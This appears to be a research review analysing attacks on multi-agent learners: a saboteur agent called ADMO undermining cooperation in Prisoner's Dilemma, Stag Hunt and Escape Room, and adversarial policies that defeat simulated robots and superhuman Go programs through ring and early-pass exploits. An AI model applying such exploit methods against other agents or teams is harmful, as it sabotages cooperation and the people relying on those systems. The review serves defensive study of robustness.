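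Suppose two agents play a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each usually cooperates half the time. Ignoring future rounds, cooperating has an influence of +1 because it gives the other player 2 more than defecting, and defecting has an influence of −1. If the Reciprocator cooperates and its partner defects, the balance changes by $-1-1=-2$. If the balance started at zero, the Reciprocator earns an extra reward of $(-2)(-1)=2$ for defecting in the next round and −2 for cooperating. If the partner had cooperated and the Reciprocator had defected, the balance would be +2. The Reciprocator would then earn 4 more in extra reward by cooperating in the next round than by defecting, which more than makes up for the 1 it loses by cooperating.

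Zhou and colleagues tested the method on the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma and on Coins, a game in which players can collect coins at each other's expense. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that they could solve exactly, two ordinary learners received about −1.98 each, close to mutual defection. When an ordinary learner played a Reciprocator, the ordinary learner received −1.06 and the Reciprocator −1.03, close to mutual cooperation. The strongest opponent was MFOS, a method trained over many runs to exploit another learner. It received −0.98 and the Reciprocator −1.06, only a small advantage for MFOS.

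Reciprocators have a weakness that matters for a persistent attacker. Influence measures departures from an agent's usual behaviour, so it shrinks to zero when that behaviour becomes predictable. Zhou and colleagues observed that when a partner had learned to cooperate almost every time, its cooperation no longer counted as a favour, and the Reciprocator began to exploit it. The partner then defected more, which made the extra rewards strong again and restored cooperation, and the cycle repeated.

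The same formula suggests that an attacker that always defects would have zero influence once the Reciprocator predicts defection. The attacker would then add nothing further to the balance, leaving the Reciprocator mainly with its extrinsic reward, which favours defection. Zhou and colleagues update their estimates of usual behaviour only periodically, using many past episodes, which slows this process but doesn't prevent it.

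### What ADMO did to Reciprocators

Li and colleagues built their attack into the Reciprocators code and report these changes in success rate:

| Game | Honest team | Team with an ADMO attacker |
|---|---|---|
| ER(4,3) | Over 80–90% | Near zero |
| ER(4,2) | Over 80–90% | Below 30% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 2, 3 and 4 agents | Approaching 90% | Below 10% |
| Stag Hunt, 2, 3 and 4 agents | Up to 80–90% | Near zero |

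These are large falls, and the honest teams did well enough to make them meaningful. However, all the honest results in Escape Room and Stag Hunt, and those with three or four players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, come from Li and colleagues' own adaptation. Zhou and colleagues did not test Reciprocators in any of these settings. The payoff table in the PIMbot paper covers only two players, so it's unclear how much a lone defector gains, or the others lose, in the larger versions.

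The paper calls Reciprocators a reward-sharing mechanism, but they don't share rewards. LIO agents send rewards to others through a separate channel, whereas a Reciprocator affects others only through its moves in the game. Li and colleagues may have added a reward channel, but they don't describe one. If they didn't, the part of ADMO that sets the rewards it sends had no effect, and the attacker did all its damage through its own moves. These results would then be evidence about hostile play alone, not about combining it with false rewards.

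#### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Li and colleagues say both that the attacker exploits the Reciprocators' willingness to reciprocate and that the team ends up mostly defecting. These outcomes give different rewards. With two players, an attacker that exploits a cooperator receives 0 per round and its victim receives −3. If both defect, each receives −2, which is worse for the attacker than the −1 it would get from mutual cooperation. If success means mutual cooperation, the success rate is zero in both cases.

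Defecting may also be the Reciprocator's best response. If the attacker defects every time, the Reciprocator loses 3 per round by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Retaliating therefore protects it, but this counts as damage in the success rate. Each agent's rewards are needed to tell whether the attacker defeated the Reciprocator or only made it stop cooperating.

The result is compatible with the findings of Zhou and colleagues, who tested Reciprocators against opponents whose objective was to maximize their own rewards. Such an opponent can learn to cooperate because retaliation lowers its reward when it harms the Reciprocator. Retaliation has much less effect on an attacker that gives a large weight to lowering the team's welfare. This attacker may accept a reward of −2 to keep its partner at −2. With three or four players, retaliation could even help the attacker if a Reciprocator's defection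 also hurts the innocent players.

#### Escape Room

The fall in ER(4,2) is the most interesting of these results because three agents can complete the task without the attacker, which cannot block the lever or the door. LIO teams still completed it when the attacker stood still or played to lose, but under this attack the success rate with three Reciprocators stayed below 30 per cent.

ADMO may have disrupted what the other three agents learned. For example, an attacker that keeps leaving through the door while two teammates pull the lever gives them −1 each time and could teach them to stop pulling. But Reciprocators might also be worse than LIO agents at working around any unhelpful teammate, since they cannot reward one another for pulling the lever. Li and colleagues report the idle attack only with LIO and the collapse in ER(4,2) only with Reciprocators. Testing an idle agent in a team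 of Reciprocators would show how much of the collapse is due to ADMO.

#### Stag Hunt

Success in Stag Hunt again fell to near zero for all three group sizes. Li and colleagues call the collapse irreversible, but they describe no test in which the attacker left or stopped attacking. The victims might recover if they still try to hunt the stag occasionally, but they might not if they have almost stopped, because they must all try at the same time to discover that hunting it is rewarded again.

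### What each measure can and cannot show

A team of four in ER(4,2) can complete the task with very different consequences for its members. In the following outcomes, everyone moves at the first step and no one makes payments:

| Outcome | Task completed | Steps | Team welfare | Attacker's reward | Others' rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest agents pull the lever; the attacker and one honest agent leave | Yes | 1 | 18 | 10 | 10, −1, −1 |
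| Two honest agents pull; one honest agent leaves; the attacker stays put | Yes | 1 | 8 | 0 | 10, −1, −1 |
| Two honest agents pull; only the attacker leaves | Yes | 1 | 8 | 10 | 0, −1, −1 |
| Nobody moves | No | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The success rate distinguishes only the last outcome from the others. It doesn't change when an attacker withholds help that the team can manage without, and it doesn't show which agents bore the burden of the success.

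Total reward captures some of the damage that the success rate misses. *IQ-Flow* (2023), which presents a method for designing incentives that make selfish agents cooperate, uses total reward to score a larger Escape Room, ER(5,2). The best possible total is 28, which fits two agents pulling the lever for −1 each and three leaving together for 10 each, so several agents can share a success. If one agent stands idle, the best total drops to 18, but the success rate can stay at 100 per cent.

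This is another reason to doubt the claim by Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues that an ER(4,2) team with an idle attacker still reaches its best total, unless their version of the game lets only one agent leave. Attacks on messages between agents can similarly lower a team's reward while rarely preventing it from completing the task.

Total reward doesn't show how the agents divided it. In the table, the attacker that stands idle and the attacker that leaves alone produce the same success, episode length and team welfare, but one earns nothing and the other earns 10.

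Even individual rewards can be misleading if they include payments, which may be worth nothing to the recipient outside its learning algorithm. Plotting extrinsic rewards and payments separately would avoid this problem.

Averages over runs can also hide how unreliable an attack is. An attacker that earns 10 in half its runs and −1 in the rest has the same average as one that earns 4.5 in every run. Li and colleagues mention wider upper tails in the attacker's results with LIO, which suggests that some runs went much better for it than others. Individual results for all ten runs would show whether the attacker usually gained a little or occasionally gained a lot.

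### Did the attacker achieve both aims at once?

ADMO is supposed to let an attacker pursue its own reward and disrupt its team at the same time, but Li and colleagues report no experiment in which the attacker clearly achieved both. The attacker's reward rose in Escape Room with LIO, where the team probably still completed the task. The team's performance collapsed in Stag Hunt and with Reciprocators, but they don't report the attacker's reward separately there.

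The rules of some games make this impossible. If the hunt fails in Stag Hunt, the attacker can earn at most 1, from a hare, compared with 5 if it cooperates. An attacker that drives success to zero therefore gives up at least 80 per cent of its possible reward. In ER(2,1) and ER(4,3), an attacker whose team always fails can earn at most 0 from the environment. The near-zero success rates in these games mean that the attacker sacrificed its own extrinsic reward, whatever weights ADMO set.

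In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an attacker can both end mutual cooperation and increase its own reward from −1 to 0 per round if its partner keeps cooperating. If the partner retaliates every time, the attacker's reward falls to −2. The reported success rate, below 10 per cent, is compatible with either result.

ER(4,2) also allows a compromise. If the team succeeds in 30 per cent of episodes and the attacker leaves through the door each time, the attacker can average a reward of up to 3. Each agent in an honest team that succeeds in 85 per cent of episodes would average about 1.7 if only one agent leaves in each success, or 3.8 if two leave together. The attacker's reward could therefore have risen or fallen while the team's success rate collapsed, so reward figures for the attacker would be more informative here than in any other experiment.

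### Simulated robots and a robot's computer

Li and colleagues demonstrated the simpler attacks, such as idling and fake incentives, with simulated robots in Gazebo, a physics simulator. They did not separately test whether ADMO defeats a robot team there.

The researchers also ran the agents' networks on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, while another machine simulated the game. ADMO caused more frequent and higher bursts of processor use but did not overload the computer. Li and colleagues say it also tended to raise the temperature slightly. Their plots support this for Reciprocators, but with LIO the runs without an attack reached slightly higher temperatures. All plotted temperatures stayed below about 54 °C. The test shows that an attacker could run ADMO on modest hardware. It doesn't measure the effect on physical robots, which Li, Guo and colleagues did measure when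 they tested an attack on ten robots in a real arena.

### Is adaptive weighting better than fixed weighting?

Li and colleagues compare ADMO with unattacked LIO and Reciprocators teams, not with an attacker that uses the same two losses and fixed weights. Their experiments can therefore show that the attack has an effect, but not that recalculating the weights at every step causes it.

Their claim that ADMO is superior rests mainly on the Escape Room results with LIO. They write that these results suggest ADMO is "more effective in a single strategy-based attacking method", presumably meaning that it works better than a single-strategy attack. But they don't plot the two kinds of attack together, and the simpler attacks were already strong in this game.

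A fair test would compare attackers trained with ADMO to attackers trained with fixed weights, ranging from almost pure self-interest to almost pure sabotage. All would have the same victims, payment budget and number of episodes. Plotting the attacker's extrinsic reward against the team's success would show which combinations each method can reach. ADMO would have an advantage if it reached combinations that none of the fixed weights did, or reached the same ones more reliably. It might also remove the need to search for good weights, which would be useful even if the attack did no more damage.

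Other researchers could run this test because Li and colleagues have released their code and experiment settings, though not their trained attackers. No independent replication or published reply appears to exist yet.

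## Why does the same attack do more damage in some environments than in others?

ADMO changed the outcome in Escape Room but had little effect on LIO agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This suggests that sequential games, in which agents act over several steps in changing states, are vulnerable, while matrix games, in which one payoff table settles everything, are not. Li and colleagues come close to this view when they put the weak effect down partly to the simplicity of the Prisoner's Dilemma. But their other results don't fit it:

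| | Little change in success | Large fall in success |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | Prisoner's Dilemma with LIO (ADMO) | Stag Hunt with LIO (ADMO); Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt with Reciprocators (ADMO) |
| Sequential games | ER(4,2) with LIO (idle attacker) | ER(2,1) and ER(4,3) with LIO (idle attacker); ER(4,2) and ER(4,3) with Reciprocators (ADMO) |

Stag Hunt is the clearest counterexample. Li and colleagues describe agents choosing simultaneously between two actions with fixed payoffs, which makes it a matrix game, although they call it a highly complex domain. The attack ruined the agents' performance under both learning methods.

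Researchers also disagree about how to separate matrix games from sequential social dilemmas. Leibo and colleagues class a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as a matrix game. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) counts the same game as a sequential social dilemma, because the players see what both did in the previous round and can respond to it. Escape Room can end after a single step. The payoffs and the number of agents the task needs explain the results better than the number of steps does.

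### Spare agents

Escape Room needs $M$ agents at the lever and at least one at the door. If $k$ attackers stand idle, $N-k$ honest agents remain, and they can complete the task only if

$$N-k\;\ge\;M+1 .$$

With one idle attacker, ER(4,2) is the only version that meets this condition, and the only one the honest agents still finished. Under the same condition, a second idle attacker should prevent them from finishing ER(4,2), but Li and colleagues did not test this.

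Li and colleagues first explained these results by redundancy in 2023. Their 2026 version adds a formula, but it uses the wrong number of honest agents. In the formula, $M^\star$ is the size of a working group, and the test is whether the remaining $N-M^\star$ honest agents can finish the task. In ER(4,2) a working group has three members, so this leaves one agent, which could never finish alone. An idle attacker removes only itself, so the test should use $N-1$ honest agents.

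The condition determines only whether a solution exists, and the agents may still fail to find it. With one idle attacker, ER(4,2) is effectively ER(3,2) for the other three agents. LIO agents learn to solve ER(3,2) and ordinary policy-gradient agents don't, so LIO's success in ER(4,2) is unsurprising. Li and colleagues report no result for Reciprocators in ER(3,2). Such a result would help show how much of the Reciprocators' collapse in ER(4,2) was due to ADMO.

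#### The cost of a task that still succeeds

Redundancy protects the success rate much better than it protects the agents' rewards. If everyone takes the right position at the first step, the best total reward with $k$ idle attackers is

$$10\,(N-M-k)-M,$$

provided that the task is still solvable. Each idle attacker therefore costs the team 10, because one agent fewer leaves through the door.

| | Best total, all honest | Best total, one idle attacker | Average per honest agent, before and after |
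|---|---|---|---|
| ER(2,1) | 9 | 0 | 4.5, then 0 |
| ER(4,2) | 18 | 8 | 4.5, then 2.7 |
| ER(4,3) | 7 | 0 | 1.75, then 0 |

Total reward falls most in ER(4,2), even though it is the only version where the task succeeds. Part of that loss is the attacker's own missed reward, but the honest agents also lose reward because they have to supply both lever-pullers themselves. Each loses about 1.8 on average, slightly more than in ER(4,3), where the success rate drops to zero. These averages assume that the honest agents share the roles evenly over many runs.

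These figures contradict Li and colleagues' claim that ER(4,2) still reaches its best total, unless their version departs from Yang and colleagues' rules by letting only one agent leave. Their honest teams may also never have learned to send two agents to the door. In that case, the idle attacker took away only a possible gain. The honest teams' total reward would show whether anything was lost.

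#### No spare agents in the other two games

Success in Stag Hunt requires every agent to take part, and mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires both players, so one unwilling participant is enough to prevent success in either game.

The main evidence that matrix games withstand the attack is the flat success rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and this would make it very weak evidence. If success means mutual cooperation, an attacker can prevent it by defecting, whatever its partner does. The success rate could then stay flat only if the attacker cooperated about as often as an honest agent, or if the honest agents rarely both cooperated in the first place, and neither would show that the game is robust.

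### What victims can fall back on

An agent's security level is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. A victim that learns to protect itself can lose no more than the difference between this level and what it earned when everyone cooperated. Leaving out payments between agents, the differences are as follows:

| Game | Reward with cooperation | Security level | Largest lasting loss |
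|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, per round | −1 | −2, by defecting | 1 |
| Stag Hunt, per hunt | 5 | 1, by hunting hares | 4 |
| ER(2,1), agent that would have left | 10 | 0, by staying put | 10 |
| ER(2,1), agent that would have pulled the lever | −1 | 0, by staying put | None (gains 1) |

On these numbers, attacks do less damage in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the other two games. The success rate there can fall from 100 per cent to zero while the victim loses only 1 in reward per round. In Escape Room, an agent can lose its whole reward of 10 when the success rate falls by the same amount.

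However, much of this contrast comes from comparing one round with a whole episode. The Prisoner's Dilemma lasts five rounds in Yang and colleagues' set-up, so a victim that defects throughout loses about 4.9 per episode after discounting. An honest agent in ER(2,1) that is equally likely to take either role expects 4.5, and an idle attacker reduces this to 0, so the losses per episode are about the same. The security level is still useful for judging how serious a collapse is, but it doesn't explain why ADMO had so little effect in one game and more in the other.

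The limit also applies only after the victim has adapted. Until then, a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma receives −3 per round against a defector, so it loses 2 instead of 1. A stag hunter whose partner hunts hares presumably receives nothing, so it loses 5 instead of 4.

Some learners do adapt. Badjatiya and colleagues tested this in the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a small grid and pick up red and blue coins. An agent gets a reward of 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. They trained one of their agents against an opponent that took every coin it could, and the agent learned to do the same. This was its best option because it could not make the opponent cooperate. But their agents had an easier task than most, because each had extracted one cooperative and one selfish policy from random games before play began and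 only had to choose between them at each step.

Other victims fail to protect themselves. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) reports that a single defector could exploit the other players in a variant of the board game Diplomacy. Some players kept disarming while their neighbours were clearly aggressive. The players were language models, not reinforcement learners, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it illustrates how players can do badly in a game with a tolerable fallback if they don't use it.

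### How much trust cooperation needs

Suppose a hare gives a reward of 1, a stag gives 5 and a failed stag hunt gives nothing. An agent in a pair should then hunt the stag only if its partner does so with a probability of at least 0.2. In a larger group, the same minimum applies to the probability that all the others hunt the stag together. If the others in a group of $N$ agents decide independently and each hunts the stag with probability $p$, the condition is $p^{\,N-1}\ge 0.2$. The minimum for each of them therefore rises from 20 per cent in a pair to 45 per cent in a group of three and 58 per cent in a group of four.

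This makes an attacker's work easier in larger groups, because the other honest agents' mistakes add to the damage. The table gives the rate of stag hunting below which the attacker makes hares the better choice for an honest agent:

| Group size | If the other honest agents always hunt the stag | If they hunt it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

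(With two agents, there is no other honest agent, so the columns are the same.)

An established group of reliable stag hunters is hard to break up, since the attacker has to abandon the hunt more than 80 per cent of the time. A group of four that is still learning is much easier to disrupt. An attacker that hunts the stag 75 per cent of the time looks fairly cooperative, but is unreliable enough to make hunting hares the better choice for the others.

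Even without an attacker, four untrained agents that choose at random have reason to give up on the stag. A stag hunter among them can expect $5\times 0.5^3$, or about 0.63, compared with 1 for a hare. Li and colleagues' honest LIO groups nevertheless improved with training at all three sizes. Payments for hunting the stag may have helped the larger groups get through this early stage, since a payment of 0.38 would close the gap.

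An attacker can also use payments to discourage stag hunting. If it pays a victim $y$ for each hare, the required probability rises from 0.2 to $(1+y)/5$. A payment of 2, LIO's maximum in Escape Room, raises it to 0.6, so in a group of four, each of the other three would have to hunt the stag 84 per cent of the time. An attacker can therefore reduce trust and raise the trust needed at the same time. Li and colleagues don't report which actions their attacker paid for in Stag Hunt.

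Their payoffs also make it worthwhile to hunt the stag with a less reliable partner than usual. In the standard Stag Hunt table that Leibo and colleagues print, and in the version that Badjatiya and colleagues use, a player should hunt the stag only if its partner does so at least half the time. The attack would probably have been easier with either of those payoff tables.

The thresholds explain why Stag Hunt is fragile, but Li and colleagues' experiment doesn't test them. Their attacker turned to hunting hares, and an attacker that never hunts the stag defeats a group whatever its threshold. A better test would fix the attacker's rate of stag hunting at several values between 0 and 1 and look for a sudden collapse near the predicted thresholds.

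In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent does better by defecting even if it trusts the other agent to cooperate. Cooperation therefore depends entirely on incentives outside the payoff table, such as payments from other agents or the prospect of retaliation. An attacker can end cooperation by removing those incentives.

### Where the attacker's goals agree and conflict

Whether an attacker can both do well and cause harm depends on the game. The table compares outcomes when the attacker cooperates, or takes its usual share of a success, with outcomes when it turns hostile. The attacker's lead is its own reward minus the others' average reward.

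| What changes | Attacker's reward | Attacker's lead | Team welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: attacker defects, partner keeps cooperating | −1 → 0 | 0 → 3 | −2 → −3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: attacker defects, partner learns to defect | −1 → −2 | 0 → 0 | −2 → −4 |
| Stag Hunt, two agents: attacker hunts hares, partner keeps hunting the stag | 5 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 10 → 1 |
| Stag Hunt, two agents: both end up hunting hares | 5 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 10 → 2 |
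| ER(2,1): attacker stays put instead of leaving | 10 → 0 | 11 → 0 | 9 → 0 |
| ER(4,2): attacker leaves alone instead of with an honest agent | 10 → 10 | 7.3 → 10.7 | 18 → 8 |

In ER(2,1), the goals conflict completely, so an attacker that mainly aims for a high reward will help the task succeed. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' findings for LIO in Escape Room.

The spare agent in ER(4,2) removes part of this conflict. The episode ends as soon as anyone leaves, so an attacker that leaves before the second honest agent reaches the door keeps its own reward of 10 and reduces the team's by 10. Redundancy therefore protects the task from an idle attacker but lets a greedy one take reward from the team.

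In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator serves all the attacker's goals, but those goals begin to conflict when the victim responds. If the victim cooperates in a fraction $f$ of rounds, an attacker that always defects averages $-2(1-f)$ per round, which is better than the −1 from mutual cooperation only when $f > 1/2$. An attacker that wants to profit must therefore keep its victim cooperating in most rounds, while one that only wants to do harm can let the victim defect.

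In Stag Hunt, a hostile attacker always gives up reward, but ADMO aims to increase its lead over its partner rather than its own reward. While the partner keeps hunting the stag, switching to hares increases that lead and lowers welfare. Hunting hares can therefore serve both of ADMO's objectives if it is set to lower welfare, which is consistent with the collapse.

ADMO had the least effect on LIO agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although by the same reasoning it should have done at least as well there. One explanation is that Li and colleagues set it to raise welfare in that experiment, so its two objectives could have nearly cancelled each other.

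### The victims' learning method matters too

Li and colleagues used the same payoff table for the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma with LIO and with Reciprocators, and got opposite results. The payoffs and the number of spare agents therefore cannot explain the difference, but how the victims learn can, because it changes the problem the attacker faces.

The LIO pair may have lost less cooperation because it had less to lose. The attackers may also have behaved differently, since an attacker among LIO agents can receive payments for cooperating, while one among Reciprocators faces retaliation if it defects. Li and colleagues also built the two sets of experiments on separate codebases, which adds further differences. LIO agents are probably not tougher, since neither they nor Reciprocators can keep mutual cooperation going alone.

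Victims' responses can also multiply the damage. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduces a set of test games in which trained agents meet unfamiliar partners. One scenario, based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, includes bots that start defecting against everyone once any agent defects against them. A single defection could spread through a group of such bots, because each one that starts defecting provokes others. Forgiving bots would contain the spread, but an attacker could exploit them for longer. The paper uses these bots to test other agents and does not measure attacks on them, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

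### Larger sequential games

In Gathering, where scarce apples made agents aggressive, Leibo and colleagues found that differences in aggression appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When aggression changed later, it almost always increased. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive, probably because removing a rival brings more reward only afterwards, when the agent has the apples to itself. But when apples regrew very quickly, even these agents stayed peaceful, because one agent could not collect them all.

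Plentiful apples seem to protect agents in Gathering as spare agents do in Escape Room. An attacker that grabs every apple it can reach would hardly hurt a rival if there are more apples than both can collect, but if apples are scarce it would leave the rival with little and might also teach it to fight. This is a prediction, because Leibo and colleagues had no attackers in their experiments. It would be easy to test by running the same greedy agent with plentiful apples and with scarce ones.

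In Wolfpack, the wolves cooperated more when the bonus for hunting together was larger, and also when the capture radius, the distance within which a wolf shares the reward, was larger. They either met first and then hunted together, or one found the prey and waited for the other. A hostile partner can exploit the waiting simply by staying away. The victim can still hunt alone for a smaller reward, so it loses more when the bonus is larger. The settings that encourage the most cooperation therefore also let an attacker do the most damage.

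These examples give some support to the idea that sequential games are more vulnerable. An attacker in Gathering can remove its rival from play, which no payoff table in PIMbot allows, and it can also choose when to attack. But sequential games also give victims more ways to respond. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained with a larger store of past experience defected less in both games. They suggest that in Gathering the extra experience helped agents evade the beam more than aim it.

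#### Cleanup and Harvest

The closest evidence from larger dilemmas comes from experiments that planted defectors to measure a game's payoffs. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) describes one by Hughes and colleagues in Cleanup, the river-cleaning game. They prevented some agents from cleaning during training and gave the others a small reward for the group's success. Agents earned more when all cooperated than when all defected, and a cooperator earned more among cooperators than among defectors. But a defector in a cooperative group earned more than the cooperators did.

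*OpenSocialJax* (2026) reports a similar pattern for OpenCleanup, with five language-model agents instructed to play either a cooperative or a self-interested role. A defector among four cooperators earned more than it would have under mutual cooperation, so the game has what Leibo and colleagues call greed. It lacks what they call fear, because a lone cooperator among defectors still earned more than a defector in a group where nobody cleaned, since there are no apples without cleaning.

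This suggests that a defector should do a different kind of damage in Cleanup than in Stag Hunt. In Stag Hunt, an agent that expects others to defect does better by defecting too, so distrust can spread until nobody cooperates. In Cleanup, such an agent does better by continuing to clean, so an attacker that refuses to clean would exploit the others without necessarily causing a collapse, much like an attacker that takes the door in Escape Room.

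An experiment in CleanUp-lite, a simplified two-player version, gives some support to the first part of this prediction. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents trained to take account of how others learn exploited ordinary learners but cooperated with agents of their own kind. These agents were trained to maximize their own reward. An attacker trained to cause harm could also "zap" the other player, freezing it for a while so that it can neither clean nor harvest. Without zapping, a player can support itself by doing both jobs, but a rival that zaps it often enough could push its security level close to zero.

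Spare agents also matter in harvest games. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) includes Commons Harvest: Partnership, in which defending a room of apples takes two players. In some of its test scenarios, the defenders need to keep out outsiders that harvest unsustainably. There is no spare defender, so a hostile partner could let the outsiders in just by leaving its post. The scenarios test whether agents can work with partners they have never met, which is close to testing them with a hostile partner, but the bots have not learned to do as much damage as possible.

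### A proposal to attack the dilemma itself

*Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI* (Fujimoto and Pedersen, 2021), a working draft on ongoing research, proposes an attack designed for social dilemmas. The attack builds on the thresholds that Leibo and colleagues use to separate cooperating from defecting policies. The attacker makes small changes to the victim's neural-network policy, each within a fixed limit $\pm\delta$, and receives a reward of 1 if the victim has failed to cooperate by the end of the episode and 0 otherwise. Over many episodes, it should learn which changes push the victim into defection. Fujimoto and Pedersen call the attack idealised because the attacker needs full access to the victim's network.

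The attack would change how the victim plays but leave the payoffs $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$ alone, so it would not be an attack on the inequalities that define a social dilemma, although it has been described as one. Attacking those inequalities would require altering rewards, as an attacker does when it rewards Stag Hunt players for hares. The thresholds are not a weakness in the victims, because researchers use them to label policies after training and the agents in Gathering and Wolfpack never use them.

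Fujimoto and Pedersen conclude that learning in sequential social dilemmas is vulnerable, but their draft includes no experiment on a social dilemma. Its one experiment uses Trade Comm, a game in which two players each hold one of 12 items, exchange one message each, and then both request a trade. Both players always receive the same reward, 1 if the requests match the items and 0 otherwise, so neither is tempted to defect.

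The attack in that experiment altered the players' shared beliefs about each other's items during training. After 1,000 episodes, unattacked groups reached the best policy close to 100 per cent of the time, and attacked groups did so much less often. Each condition had five runs. The changes to the beliefs were large, with step sizes of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result shows that badly corrupted beliefs disrupt coordination, but it provides no evidence about attacks on cooperation where agents have a reason to defect.

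The proposal would have a clearer target in agents like those of Badjatiya and colleagues, which choose at each step between ready-made cooperative and selfish policies. The attacker would only have to change that choice, without teaching the agent how to defect, because the agent could already carry out the selfish policy competently.

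## How do attacks work when the agents compete?

In a competitive game, the attacker has to find behaviour that the victim handles badly, because there is no cooperation to break and the victim already expects an opponent. Attackers usually do this by training an opponent, called an adversarial policy, against a frozen victim. The attacker acts only through moves that any player could make, without tampering with the victim's inputs or parameters.

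### Robots that win by falling over

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced this attack in four games between simulated robots. The victims had trained by self-play, practising against earlier versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. The attacker trained for 20 million. It saw the victim's actions but not the victim's network, and got a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

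Because the victim's policy $\pi_v$ is fixed, the two-player game becomes a one-player problem. If the attacker takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability

$$P_\alpha(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{b}\pi_v(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b),$$

where $b$ runs over the victim's possible actions.

In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of games. The attacker's blocker won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It collapsed into a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

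To find out why the attacker wins, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's movements from the runner by always showing the blocker in a typical starting position. The runner then beat the attacker in 99 per cent of games. Hiding a normal blocker's movements hurt the runner instead, raising the blocker's win rate from 47 to 78 per cent. The attacker therefore wins through what the runner sees, not by getting in its way.

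Strange behaviour alone achieved very little in this game, where blockers that lay lifeless or moved at random won less than 1 per cent of the time. But in a penalty shoot-out, such opponents won 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so part of the attack's success there may not require training.

The attack was also less reliable in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but the attacker won only 62 and 45 per cent of games against two others, fewer than normal opponents did. The attacker did badly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because only 15 of the numbers the victim observes describe the attacker's joints, compared with 24 for humanoids. Four-legged robots are presumably also harder to topple, so this comparison doesn't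 isolate the cause.

Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. But a runner that practised only against the attacker forgot how to beat a normal blocker. Mixing in games against a normal blocker reduced the forgetting but didn't eliminate it. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first attacker, by lying down and tripping the runner. This suggests that retraining fixed the original confusion but not the runner's general weakness.

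### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, so better players might have resisted the attacks. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the program searches through possible continuations before each move. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

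The attacker also searches, but it uses a copy of KataGo's network to predict the victim's replies. It can run the network on any position but cannot see its parameters, which Wang and colleagues call gray-box access. (Liu and Lai use the term differently.) An untrained attacker would lose every game against KataGo and learn slowly, so the attacker trained first against early, weak versions and then against stronger ones.

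The first attack exploited the scoring rules. Under the rules KataGo trained on, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones. The attacker left a few stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo then passed as if the game were over, the attacker passed too, and KataGo lost on points. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

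They repeated the attack on this patched version and found a deeper weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. Training this attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker still plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs.

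Two other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness, although the attacker, without further training, won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. After studying the attacker's games, a Go expert on the research team played without computer help and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Once someone has found a weakness like this, other attackers may not need access to the victim's network to exploit it.

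### What retraining repaired

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. In one, a victim and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The first five rows below come from Wang and colleagues and the others from Tseng and colleagues.

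| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Early pass | No search | 99.9% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | Ring, after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | Ring, after more training | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring, after more training | 4,096 | 65% |
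| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring, after more training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Victim after nine rounds | Ring, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Victim after nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
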